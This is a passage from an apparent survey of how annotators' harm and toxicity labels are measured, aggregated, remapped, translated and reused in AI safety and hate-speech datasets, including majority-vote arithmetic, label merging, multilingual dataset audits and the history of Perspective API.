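Röttger and colleagues found that most makers of language datasets neither encouraged annotators to give their own views nor ruled this out. Someone who reuses such a dataset cannot tell whether annotators disagreed because they made mistakes in applying a rule, because the rule was unclear, or because they held different views. A later team could correct the first two kinds of disagreement, but the third shows how people's views differ, and correcting it would falsify the data.

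How a later team should interpret the labels depends on whether the annotators were applying a rule or giving their own opinions. A kappa of 0.20 would be a serious fault in a dataset meant to apply a rule, but in a survey of opinions it may only mean that the subject is contested. A classifier trained on the majority label might reproduce a policy or just the preference of the particular annotators. Even a definition in the documentation may not help much, since the group with the short definition behaved as though it had none. A later user needs the full guidelines, the exact question and each annotator's answer to find out which approach the makers followed in practice.

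### Measuring agreement

Dataset makers usually report a measure of agreement as evidence of quality. Simple percentages can mislead. If two annotators each label 95% of posts harmless at random, without reading them, they will agree on about 90% of posts. Krippendorff's alpha, like Fleiss' kappa, allows for this. It compares how much annotators disagree about the same item with how much they would disagree if someone shuffled all the labels among the items:

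alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when annotators always agree, 0 when they agree no more than the shuffled labels do, and negative when they disagree more than chance would predict. It can be calculated even when some annotators skipped items, and on a numerical scale it can give more weight to a gap between 1 and 9 than to a gap between 4 and 5. A common standard is 0.8 or higher.

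A high alpha means that annotators gave similar answers, so another group recruited and instructed in the same way would probably do so too. The answers can still be wrong, because annotators can agree for reasons unrelated to whether the label is correct.

Annotators who agree may all be following a poor rule. In *The disciplinary soul of AI*, Ahmed (2026), who also worked on *The Consensus Trap*, describes six annotators in Bangladesh, three Hindu and three Muslim, who rated more than 4,000 posts about religious conflict for toxicity from 1 to 10. One post said that the hijab and peace hardly go together and that people should choose one and ban the other. Because it named nobody and made no explicit threat of violence, the rules pushed annotators towards a score of two or three. Ahmed reports that one young woman recognised it as the kind of sentence that has come before real attacks,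 but felt she had to give the low score to keep the work. If all six annotators had complied as she did, their agreement would have been excellent. This is a single case, told by a critic of the industry.

Annotators may also share a source of error. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that working under the same stressful conditions could shift annotators' preferences in the same direction, and they outline a plan for testing this. Averaging would not remove such a shift, and agreement checks would not reveal it. There is better evidence for a related problem in the growing number of projects where a model proposes labels and people check them. Munir and colleagues cite several studies in which people tended to confirm a plausible suggestion, so two annotators may agree because both accepted the same wrong label.

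Dataset makers can raise a dataset's agreement score by removing annotators who dissent. Munir and colleagues argue that standard agreement measures give them an incentive to do this, because the dataset then looks better.

Measures of agreement can also contradict one another. In Aroyo and colleagues' data on chatbot safety, Latino annotators agreed with each other more than any other ethnic group by one measure of reliability, but white annotators agreed most by another, the share of people who chose the most popular answer. Similar totals can also hide changes in individual labels. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) labelled 400 items from a widely used preference dataset twice and counted 162 harmful responses in one round and 170 in the other. Yet a measure of agreement similar to Fleiss' kappa was only 0.50, so many responses must have changed category.

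### Taking a majority vote

Dataset makers usually aggregate annotators' labels by majority vote. The effect on a group with a minority view can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Suppose each person in one group has a 0.2 probability of finding a comment harmful, and each person in another group has a 0.9 probability. A dataset maker draws five annotators at random from a large pool and labels the comment harmful if at least three flag it.

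If the second group makes up a fifth of the pool, the chance that a randomly drawn annotator flags the comment is

*p* = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34

The chance of a "harmful" label is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five annotators flag it:

P(harmful) = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The numbers 10, 5 and 1 are the numbers of ways to choose which annotators flag the comment. With *p* = 0.34, the sum is 0.171 + 0.044 + 0.005, or about 22%. If the second group is half the pool, *p* rises to 0.55, and the sum is 0.337 + 0.206 + 0.050, or about 59%. Recruiting a different mix of annotators therefore makes the label almost three times as likely to be "harmful", without any annotator changing their mind about the comment or making a mistake.

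One might hope that more annotators would solve this, but they make the composition of the pool matter more:

| Second group's share of the pool | "Harmful" with 5 annotators | "Harmful" with 101 annotators |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 22% | Less than 0.1% |
| One half | 59% | 84% |

With five annotators, chance sometimes gives the smaller group a majority, but with 101 the label nearly always matches the majority view of the pool. In this example, that majority view changes when *p* reaches 0.5, which happens when the second group makes up about 43% of the pool. Adding annotators makes the label more repeatable, but it does not correct for a pool that under-represents the people who see the harm.

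Real disagreements are less tidy than two groups with fixed probabilities, but collecting more labels does not make them disappear. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a task that looks much more objective than judging harm. Annotators' disagreements persisted as the researchers collected more ratings, and noise alone could not explain them.

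### When experts and crowds disagree

Aroyo and colleagues built DICES to examine such differences in judgements of chatbot safety. Its conversations came from people who tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. For the part of the dataset with the most balanced pool of annotators, the researchers recruited 123 Americans across ethnic and age groups. Each annotator judged all 350 conversations on 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation and similar problems. The researchers then removed 19 annotators whose work looked careless, for example those who were suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, which left 104 judgements per conversation.

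An annotator who answered "yes" to any of the 16 questions counted as judging the conversation unsafe, and a majority vote among the annotators then decided the crowd's label. The first rule is strict, but the second can override the concerns of nearly half the annotators. About 60% of the individual judgements were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

An expert at the company also labelled each conversation, and five other experts checked the label. The expert and the crowd's majority disagreed on 34% of conversations. In 30%, only the expert considered the conversation unsafe, and in 4%, only the crowd's majority did. The share of conversations counted as unsafe would therefore be 26 percentage points lower if a team used the crowd's majority labels as its ground truth instead of the expert's.

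The crowd did not necessarily miss real dangers. The experts belonged to the group that writes the company's annotation guidelines, so they were probably better at applying the company's policy, which is different from knowing what users would find harmful. Aroyo and colleagues do not treat either set of labels as the truth, and they say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from careless answers and badly designed questions.

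### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) show in *Position* that filtering out careless annotators, which looks like a neutral way to improve the data, can change what counts as harmful. They build on a long-standing result from survey research that people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion. In one dataset of ratings for chatbot responses, an annotator had scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In Li and colleagues' data on harmful requests, they found three pairs that asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's two ratings for such a pair were more than 30 points apart.

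To find out what this does to labels, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each annotator *a* an inconsistency score for each theme *t*, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency(*a*, *t*) = variance of *a*'s ratings within *t* ÷ average variance of equally large random sets of *a*'s ratings

A low score means that the annotator gave similar ratings to requests on the same theme. Annotators with below-median scores rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the others did. The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators and labelled a request harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority label for 18.6% of requests.

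The headline figure of 18.6% seems too high. According to the paper's appendix, the label flipped for 17 of the 150 requests (about 11%) when panels came only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and for another 11 when panels came only from the less consistent half. The headline figure matches the two counts added together, so it overstates the effect of the filter.

The inconsistency score may also misjudge annotators, because Li and colleagues deliberately included requests that varied widely in harmfulness. Annotators who noticed these differences would vary their ratings within a theme and so look less reliable than those who reacted only to the theme. The 13-point gap may therefore reflect two styles of judgement rather than good and bad annotators. Either way, removing half the annotators to improve quality changed about one label in nine, and a later user who received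 only the final labels would not know about the change. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering leads to better models.

### Keeping the disagreement

Instead of reducing the answers to one label, dataset makers can publish every annotator's answer, and researchers have developed several ways to use them:

- A model can learn to predict the share of annotators who would choose each label. Researchers may then score it by adding up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. If annotators split 60–40 and the model predicts 80–20, the distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.
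- A model can learn to predict each annotator separately. Röttger and colleagues cite work in which such models were better than ordinary ones even at predicting the single majority label.
- Annotators can discuss their reasons before they settle on a label. Munir and colleagues cite research in a conflict zone where disagreement over hate speech reached 71%, and argue that discussion among local experts can bring out context that a vote would miss.

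*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that makes the choice of annotators explicit. The person using the system decides who should sit on a jury, for instance how many seats should go to women or to Black annotators. A model trained on the individual labels then draws annotators who fit those seats from the dataset, predicts how each would judge a new comment, and combines their predicted verdicts. It repeats the draw many times so that the result does not depend on one selection of jurors. According to Munir and colleagues, changing the jury's composition altered 14% of toxicity classifications.

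The best argument for keeping all the labels is that aggregation cannot be undone. Researchers who have the individual answers can take a majority vote, set a lower threshold or look at one group's answers, but they can do none of these with only the final label. Jigsaw's toxicity scores keep some of this information, because they preserve the share of annotators who objected but not who those annotators were.

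Researchers can also use individual answers to see where a single label loses little information. Röttger and colleagues cite a survey in eight countries in which people differed widely over sexually explicit language but agreed that support for mass murder or human trafficking was very harmful.

However, keeping disagreement also keeps careless answers. A model that learns to imitate the annotator who scored a greeting at 10, 50 and 100 has not learned anyone's values. Keeping disagreement is also expensive to do well. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. Sap and colleagues had 641 annotators, but they labelled only 15 posts.

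### Why a platform may need one rule

A platform has to decide whether each post stays up, and users can reasonably expect it to treat similar posts alike. For this reason, *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends the prescriptive approach for a content moderation system. A court applying a statute on incitement has a similar need for consistency. If the outcome depended on which five people saw a post, its author could not know in advance what was allowed.

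Röttger and colleagues point out that people can also read and dispute written guidelines, whereas a majority vote leaves no statement of the view behind the label. When annotators are supposed to follow guidelines, each disagreement reveals either an error to correct or a gap in the guidelines to fill.

Annotation guidelines never cover every case. Facebook's moderators had about 300 pages of guidelines, according to a 2021 leak, and Röttger and colleagues note that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. They recommend a varied group of annotators even for prescriptive work, because people use their own judgement where the rules don't settle a case. The Bangladeshi case suggests another reason for variety, since annotators who know a community may be the first to notice that a rule fails there, provided they can say so without losing their pay.

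The two approaches can be combined. A platform could collect individual views while it is deciding on a policy, then have annotators apply the finished policy. A majority vote on the earlier opinions could not replace the second step, because those annotators were never asked to apply the policy. Publishing the individual answers along with the instructions would serve both purposes for a dataset that other people will reuse, although it may make annotators easier to identify.

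None of these methods determines whose view should govern. In jury learning, someone has to allocate the seats. An accurate survey of Americans would include people who score high on the scale of racist beliefs, but their share of the population doesn't justify giving them the same share of influence over what counts as racist. It is often sensible to give more weight to the people a comment targets, because they may recognise threats that others miss. But a comment can target several groups, and members of the same group disagree. In the example of the two groups, the 0.9 could come from people who understand a coded insult or from people who have misunderstood a joke. The probabilities are the same either way, so whoever chooses the label has to look at the comment and the reasons people give.

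## What changes when labels are copied, merged or translated

The people who reuse a dataset's final labels usually had no part in making them. They may copy the labels unchanged, but they often merge categories, pool several datasets or translate the items into another language. Each of these steps can change what counts as harmful without anyone rereading the items.

### How few datasets most researchers use

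Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how far machine-learning researchers rely on the same datasets. They used Papers With Code, a catalogue that linked papers to their datasets and to tasks such as face recognition. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

G = Σ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| ÷ (2*n*²*m*)

Here *n* is the number of datasets, *x*ᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset *i*, *m* is the average number of uses, and the sum covers every pair of datasets in both orders. Koch and colleagues multiply the result by *n* ÷ (*n* − 1) to correct for small numbers of datasets. The corrected value is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if one dataset accounts for every use. Suppose a task has four datasets, and papers use one of them seven times and the others once each. The sum is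 36, so G is 36 ÷ 80 = 0.45, and the corrected value is 0.60, the same as for the median task in 2020.

Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after allowing for the size and age of each task. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of all uses. In the median task, datasets borrowed from other tasks made up 57.8% of use. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation tested their models on a dataset made for that task.

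For language tasks, the median share of borrowing was only 27.4% and concentration rose less, so the overall figures probably overstate the pattern for text safety datasets. The catalogue data also group researchers who added new annotations to a borrowed dataset with those who imported it whole. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that sharing datasets makes results comparable and gives small institutions access to data they could not afford to collect.

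Newer figures also show heavy reuse, although none is specific to safety research. On Hugging Face in March 2023, the 82 most popular of 24,065 datasets accounted for 80% of downloads, according to *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024). Hugging Face (2026) reports that the site has since passed 500,000 public datasets, so that share may have changed. In research on recommender systems, which suggest products or films, *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) counted 270 datasets in 517 papers and found that a small number dominated. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) found that 116 of the 172 datasets in its sample of education research came from earlier publications.

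### Four routes from old labels to new uses

Huang and Yang (2026), in *SoK*, distinguish four ways in which researchers reuse labels. Their field is network security: they audited 13 datasets for identifying which app or website produced a stretch of encrypted internet traffic. The same routes are easy to find in safety research and the fields around it:

- **Direct reuse.** Researchers take the items, labels and categories as they are.
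- **Label remapping.** Researchers convert the labels of one classification scheme into those of another, for instance by merging "insult" and "threat" into "toxic".
- **Task redefinition.** Researchers keep the items but use them to answer a different question. ImageNet's makers built it for recognising objects, and others now use it to test image generation.
- **Combining sources.** Researchers pool several datasets under one scheme. To test guard models, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-UBench*, brought 37 sources and about 184,000 items under ten categories of risk.

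Huang and Yang point out that none of these routes adds evidence for the original labels. If the collectors attributed a connection to the wrong app, the label is still wrong after ten more studies have used it. The annotators of Civil Comments rated replies without seeing the comments being answered, and converting their scores later cannot supply that context.

### Why remapping cannot restore a distinction

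Let *f*(*x*) be the original label of an item *x*, and let *g* be the rule that converts old labels into new ones. The new label is then *g*(*f*(*x*)). If two items *x* and *y* had the same original label, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*), and so

*g*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*y*))

whatever the rule *g* may be. A remapping can keep the distinctions in the original scheme or remove some, but it cannot bring back one that *f* erased. For example, if the original annotators used "offensive" both for a vicious insult and for friendly swearing, no conversion table can separate the two.

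When existing labels can't be converted directly, someone has to go back to the items. Wang, Chen and colleagues converted labels directly where the old categories fitted their own. Where labels were missing, contradictory or too coarse, they had several language models relabel the items, then had people correct the labels with low agreement.

Merging categories can substantially change a classifier's score, even though it requires no new judgement about any single post. If annotators labelled 60 of 1,000 posts hateful, 300 offensive and 640 normal, a researcher who needs a yes-or-no label for "harmful" has to decide whether it includes the offensive posts. The dataset is 36% positive if it does and 6% positive if it doesn't.

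Suppose one classifier flags exactly the hateful and offensive posts, and another flags exactly the hateful ones. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are labelled harmful, and recall is the share of posts labelled harmful that the classifier flags.

| Offensive posts | Share labelled harmful | Classifier that flags hateful and offensive posts | Classifier that flags only hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|
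| Count as harmful | 36% | Precision 100%, recall 100% | Precision 100%, recall 17% |
| Count as harmless | 6% | Precision 17%, recall 100% | Precision 100%, recall 100% |
| Dropped from the test | 8.6% | Precision 100%, recall 100% | Precision 100%, recall 100% |

Each classifier scores perfectly under one rule and poorly under the other. Dropping the offensive posts avoids having to choose a rule, but the two classifiers then get the same score even though they disagree about 300 posts in every 1,000.

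### How published studies merge the same labels

Researchers make these choices differently. In the HateXplain dataset, three annotators labelled each post from Twitter or Gab, a social network with little moderation, as hate speech, offensive or normal. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) counts the offensive posts as non-hate, so 31% of the 1,924 posts in its test set are classed as hate. Counting offensive posts as hate would have raised that share to 59%.

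In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) drop all of HateXplain's offensive posts, but they relabel some offensive tweets as hate in another dataset. That dataset has about 25,000 tweets, and Sap and colleagues had found that its "offensive" labels were associated with African American English. If most annotators called a tweet offensive but at least one called it hate speech, Shubeli and colleagues count it as hate. They drop the other offensive tweets, which leaves about 8,900 of the 25,000.

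This rule supplied 69.8% of the hateful examples in that dataset. The extra examples were useful because, by these figures, only about 1,400 tweets had a majority for hate speech. But the majority had put most of the new version's "hate" tweets in a milder category, and some of the skew against African American English may have come with them.

A single annotator's vote can therefore have opposite effects within one study. One vote for hate speech turns an offensive tweet into a hateful one. In HateXplain, when a post's three annotators each chose a different label, one of them also voted for hate speech, yet Shubeli and colleagues count the post as not hateful. Paschalides and colleagues leave such posts out. Two papers that report results on HateXplain may thus differ in which posts they include as well as in what the labels mean.

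The share of labels that a conversion changes is a poor measure of the damage it does. Huang and Yang showed this with 84,990 connections from 47 phone apps, where each connection had a well-supported label. They replaced each connection's label with the most common app among the other connections in the same recording. Only 4.54% of the labels changed, but 23 of the 47 apps disappeared from the training labels because they were rare and always shared a recording with an app that had more connections.

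Huang and Yang then trained a simple classifier on each version and scored both against the original labels. The one trained on the altered labels had higher overall accuracy, 30.4% compared with 25.4%, because it was better at recognising common apps. When every app counted equally, its accuracy was lower, 15.1% compared with 25.6%. A rare kind of harm could disappear from a merged safety dataset in the same way, even as overall accuracy improved.

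### Testing a classifier on another dataset

Paschalides and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, separately on each of three hate speech datasets to measure how much a classifier's performance drops outside the dataset it was trained on. They scored it by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and weights both classes equally. The model scored between 0.80 and 0.82 on held-out posts from the same dataset.

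Measuring Hate Speech is a set of comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. The model trained on it scored only 0.27 on HateCheck, a set of test cases written to probe particular abilities. A model that labelled every HateCheck text harmless would score about 0.24. The model trained on HateXplain did little better, at 0.33.

Paschalides and colleagues warn against blaming failed transfers between datasets on differing definitions alone, and the one transfer that worked supports them. A model trained on Dynamic, a dataset of texts that annotators wrote to fool classifiers, scored 0.85 on HateCheck, even though the two datasets define hate differently. Dynamic excludes attacks on people solely for being men, such as "Men make bad nurses", whereas HateCheck lists sex among its protected characteristics. People wrote both sets of texts to test classifiers, and that similarity seems to have mattered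 more than the difference in definitions.

To isolate the effect of definitions, Paschalides and colleagues gave seven models the same posts from four datasets, with and without the relevant dataset's definition. Adding the definition changed up to 28% of a model's answers. However, agreement with the dataset's labels improved significantly in only eight of the 28 model-dataset pairs and worsened significantly in another eight.

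The models may have misapplied the definitions, or the annotators may never have followed them closely, as happened when Röttger and colleagues gave annotators only a short definition. The definition from HateXplain's makers was also unclear, so Paschalides and colleagues had to borrow one from the earlier dataset whose categories HateXplain adopted. Whatever the cause of the mismatch, a user cannot reliably recover a dataset's labelling rule by pasting its published definition into a prompt.

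Larger language models transfer much better than older classifiers. Shubeli and colleagues trained BERT, an earlier model in the same family as DistilBERT, on one hate speech dataset and tested it on another, using three datasets in all. On average, BERT scored a random hateful post above a random harmless one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. LLaMA-3, a general-purpose model from Meta that they had not fine-tuned on any of the three datasets, did so 87% of the time. Much of the older classifiers' difficulty therefore came from their own narrowness rather than from conflicts between labels.

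But Shubeli and colleagues had removed many of the disputed posts from two of their three datasets, including all those that most HateXplain annotators called offensive. When Paschalides and colleagues kept those posts and asked models to choose among all three categories, even OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had a macro-F1 of only 0.60 and labelled 42% of the offensive posts as hate speech. A simple classifier based on counts of words and letter sequences, trained on HateXplain's own labels, scored 0.64. The most likely explanation is that the boundary between "offensive" and "hate speech" is partly a convention of that dataset, which a model can learn from the dataset's labels but not from general knowledge of the language.

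### Training one model on many schemes

Earlier attempts to pool hate speech datasets reduced every label to yes or no. One such collection, MetaHate, combined 36 English datasets. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, also combined 36 datasets, with about 650,000 examples, but kept each dataset's own categories. They turned each label into the answer to a question, such as whether a text should be classified as hateful, and trained a single language model on all the questions and answers. This is a form of instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and correct responses.

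The model trained on the pooled datasets beat versions trained on one dataset at a time on 14 of 17 test tasks, with an average score of 70.3 against 68.0. Because Edman and colleagues kept the original categories, they rarely had to decide which dataset was right. They had to choose only when the same text was labelled harmful in one dataset and harmless in another, and then they kept the harmful label. This affected 75 examples, but the check caught only exact duplicates. Two datasets can also label similar posts differently, which no automatic comparison of the texts would reveal.

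To find out whether the model had learned something general, Edman and colleagues retrained it without the dataset it would be tested on. The average fell from 70.3 to 56.4, compared with 50.4 for the original model without any of this training. Most of the gain therefore depended on having seen that dataset's labels or texts.

Scores fell most on two questions about hateful tweets in HatEval, a dataset about hatred of women and immigrants. One asked whether the hate was "targeted". HatEval's guidelines use that word only for attacks on an individual, while other datasets also use it for attacks on a group. The model scored 80.0 on these questions when its training data included HatEval and 29.3 when it didn't, which is lower than the untrained model's 33.3. The model had probably learned the other datasets' meaning of "targeted", although those datasets also contained very different proportions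 of targeted posts.

Edman and colleagues left definitions out of their questions because many of the datasets did not provide them. They consider adding guidelines in future, but note that a guideline with fixed wording would mainly identify the dataset to the model. A model that handles conflicting schemes in this way has learned several local conventions, and its users still have to choose which one to apply to a new post.

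### Translating the items but keeping the labels

A team that translates a dataset usually keeps the original labels. If *t*(*x*) is the translation of an item *x*, this assumes that

*f*(*t*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

or, in words, that competent speakers of the other language would give the translation the same label. The assumption is reasonable for a plain request for bomb-making instructions, but riskier for slurs, euphemisms and hints, which depend on local usage.

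Edman and colleagues' results offer some indirect support for this worry. Full training on English data made their model worse than the original at classifying hate speech in other languages, and it did notably badly on slurs. However, the long training in English may simply have weakened its command of those languages.

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examines what these datasets contain for speakers of Hausa, Swahili and French, chosen to represent low, medium and high availability of data. A developer may report that a model passed safety tests in fourteen languages, but the quality of the data can differ greatly among them. The researchers therefore audited each "slice", meaning one language within one dataset. They covered 20 datasets and 25 slices: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French, including one slice from a new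 test of an existing dataset.

They filled in the same 31 fields for every slice. The fields cover how people produced the items, who reviewed them in the slice's language, how much annotators agreed, which harms the items cover, and whether anyone can obtain the data. They checked the answers against the paper's description of its methods, the online repository and, where possible, the released files.

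This procedure identified material whose origin secondary descriptions had obscured. Those descriptions made it sound as if native speakers had written TukaBench, a set of test prompts for African languages. According to its paper, the prompts were written in English and machine-translated before native speakers edited them. UbuntuGuard, which tests whether models apply safety policies, is advertised as expert-written, but experts wrote only the English starting material. In both cases, a close reading of the paper's methods was enough to find this out.

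UbuntuGuard also allows an unusually clean comparison between Hausa and Swahili, because both went through the same process. One native speaker per language checked 20 samples. The conversations met the project's minimum translation quality score of 70 in both languages. The written policies scored 93.3 in Swahili but only 66.4 in Hausa, and the Hausa versions were released anyway. A model that gives a wrong verdict on the Hausa material may therefore have misapplied the policy or received a badly translated one.

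Translating a dataset can carry over its categories along with its text. Most of the translated datasets in the audit use harm taxonomies that began in English. Categories may also fit poorly when researchers design one scheme for several countries. In XtremeSpeech, local fact-checkers in Kenya sorted passages into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech, and their agreement was low, with a kappa of only 0.13. Onuoha and colleagues take this as a sign that the boundaries between the categories did not match distinctions the annotators themselves made. That is plausible, but agreement may also have been low because grading the severity of speech is hard in any country.

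### The same tweets under several names

Swahili has more slices in the audit than French, which might suggest that it is better served. But four of the ten draw on largely the same tweets:

- AfriSenti labels tweets as positive, negative or neutral in sentiment.
- PolitiKweli labels tweets about an election as true or false.
- AfriHate takes AfriSenti's negative tweets, PolitiKweli and an older collection of Kenyan hate speech, and relabels them as hateful, abusive or neither.
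- A dataset of political hate speech merges AfriSenti, PolitiKweli and the same Kenyan collection into 101,014 items.

Counting that last dataset as new material would roughly quadruple the apparent amount of Swahili data. Testing a model on both AfriHate and the political dataset also does not amount to two independent tests. An odd choice by the people who first collected the tweets would affect both results, and agreement between the results would look like confirmation.

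Filtering that suits a dataset's original task can also cause problems when the dataset is reused for another. Onuoha and colleagues found that the makers of one sentiment dataset had deleted offensive posts while collecting it, which was sensible for studying sentiment. Researchers later used the dataset for safety work, where the deleted posts would have been among the most useful.

Several teams have labelled the same tweets under different schemes, so a researcher could compare the labels and estimate how much a tweet's label depends on the scheme rather than the text. Onuoha and colleagues suggest such a study but did not carry it out.

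### Harms with no native examples

The datasets in the audit use at least ten incompatible schemes for harm, so Onuoha and colleagues had to do some remapping of their own, into six categories. They handled it more carefully than most. They mapped a label by its definition rather than its name, recorded it under two categories if it covered both, and kept the original wording so that others could redo the mapping. The result shows where each language has native material, which speakers wrote in that language or researchers collected from it:

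| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted translation only | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Partly native (incitement) | Translated only |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Adapted translation only | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Translated or synthetic only | Native | Translated only |

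Neither African language has native examples of self-harm or sexual content, and no data of any kind was found for self-harm in Hausa. People often refer to both subjects indirectly, so a translated English prompt may not contain the phrases that a Hausa speaker in distress would use. A guard model could do well on every available Hausa test without ever being given such a phrase.

Swahili has native examples in as many categories as French, so a shortage of data in smaller languages does not explain the whole table. Swahili also has native examples of misinformation, which French lacks. Onuoha and colleagues attribute this to local researchers who responded to a particular election. The examples available in a language depend on what people there had a reason to collect.

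The table also leaves out data that fit none of its six categories. These include native prompts about violence against individuals in one Hausa dataset, and a Swahili test of fraud and leaks of private information by AI agents, to which Kenya's AI safety institute contributed. No independent native speakers checked the mapping, and only one person assessed each slice, so the audit has no measure of agreement between assessors.

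Onuoha and colleagues count 20 datasets, including NaijaOffens, a Hausa dataset whose makers announced it but never released it. They also think their search, which relied on citations and targeted queries, probably missed relevant work in Hausa and Swahili. An empty cell in the table therefore means that they found nothing, and a developer who speaks the language might still know where to look.

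## How one toxicity score came to filter, label and grade

Researchers who study millions of texts cannot ask people to label each one, so they often use a classifier. For toxicity, the usual choice has been Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. It gives a short text a score between 0 and 1. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end on 31 December 2026 because demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen.

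*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) argues from the API's history that researchers should build and govern the measuring tools they rely on. Much of its case concerns language models, where researchers used the same toxicity score to label data for a model, choose its training text and grade what it wrote, so a mistake in the score could pass through every step unnoticed.

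### What the score means

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* gives much the same definition as the Civil Comments paper: a toxic comment is not only rude or unreasonable but also "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues report that the annotation scheme required only one of these two conditions. If *R* means that a comment is rude and *L* that it is likely to drive people away, the two rules are:

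published definition: toxic = *R* and *L*

annotation scheme: toxic = *R* or *L*

Some comments are toxic under the annotation scheme but not under the published definition. One example is a congratulatory message full of swear words, which may be rude but not drive anyone away. Another is a polite message that mentions where a commenter's children go to school, which may silence that person without being rude.

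The mismatch may not affect all of Jigsaw's data. Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* reprints the label descriptions from Jigsaw's contests, and these keep both conditions. However, they refer to comments that would make "you" leave, while the definition refers to "someone". An annotator who is used to insults might stay in a discussion that a newcomer would quit.

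Whether toxic comments drive people away is disputed. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media, and a study in which toxic conversations on Twitter attracted more replies. These results describe users as a whole, so the people under attack may still have left while others stayed to watch. But they suggest that the effect depends on the reader, which a score based on the text alone cannot reflect.

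Published explanations of the score also differ. A user of Detoxify, an open alternative from the company Unitary, quotes Perspective's documentation as saying that a score of 0.8 means eight in ten people would find the comment toxic. Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, says the score measures how similar a comment is to ones that people have called toxic. Under both accounts, a higher score does not mean a more severe comment.

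Hartmann and colleagues point out a further complication: Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of comments of which half were toxic. Real collections contain far fewer. Suppose that a score *s* is the correct probability of toxicity in the balanced set, and that a website differs from that set only in its share of toxic comments, π. The probability that a comment on the website with score *s* is toxic is then

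P(toxic | *s*) = *s*π ÷ [*s*π + (1 − *s*)(1 − π)]

A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that a comment is toxic if half of all comments are toxic, but about a 17% chance if only 5% are. A fixed cut-off therefore produces many more false alarms on a polite website than on a hostile one.

Readers may also disagree too much for a single number to represent their judgments. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments they rated.

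### Why so many researchers adopted it

Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of academic papers, followed up citations, and found 241 papers that use or study Perspective:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| A system to compare other classifiers with | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering text used to train language models | 29 |
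| Criticism of the tool itself | 18 |

One person sorted the papers. A language model used as a check chose the same type of use in 80% of cases, so the breakdown by type is less certain than the total. The table also understates Jigsaw's influence because the search excluded papers that used only its contest data.

Perspective became available when researchers needed such a tool. Online harassment was a prominent public problem, and Germany passed a law in 2017 requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal posts. Perspective was free, required no preparation of the text and returned a single number in about a tenth of a second. Jigsaw, the Google company that made it, had worked with Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, and also helped build a moderation tool used by the *New York Times*. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day.

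Perspective's popularity then became a reason to use it. Once major benchmarks included it, researchers who chose a different scorer could no longer compare their results with those of earlier papers. Hartmann and colleagues don't measure how much each reason mattered, but the need for comparable results explains why researchers kept using Perspective after its faults were well known.

Some researchers used Perspective to measure things it was not built for. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which researchers compared Perspective's scores with people's judgements of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Even at the best cut-off, the F1 score was only 0.33 out of a possible 1. Perspective also performs unevenly across the 18 languages it covers. In one test, it gave a Hindi insult a score of 0.10 and the English equivalent 0.97.

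### How the score labels, trains, filters and grades

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), the benchmark that did most to establish Perspective in language-model research, used Perspective scores to select and label its prompts. Gehman and colleagues took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored them with Perspective, and chose 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. They then cut each sentence in two, scored both halves, and used the first halves as prompts, labelling a prompt "toxic" if it scored above 0.5. About 22,000 of the 100,000 prompts received this label, and no annotator had read them to decide it.

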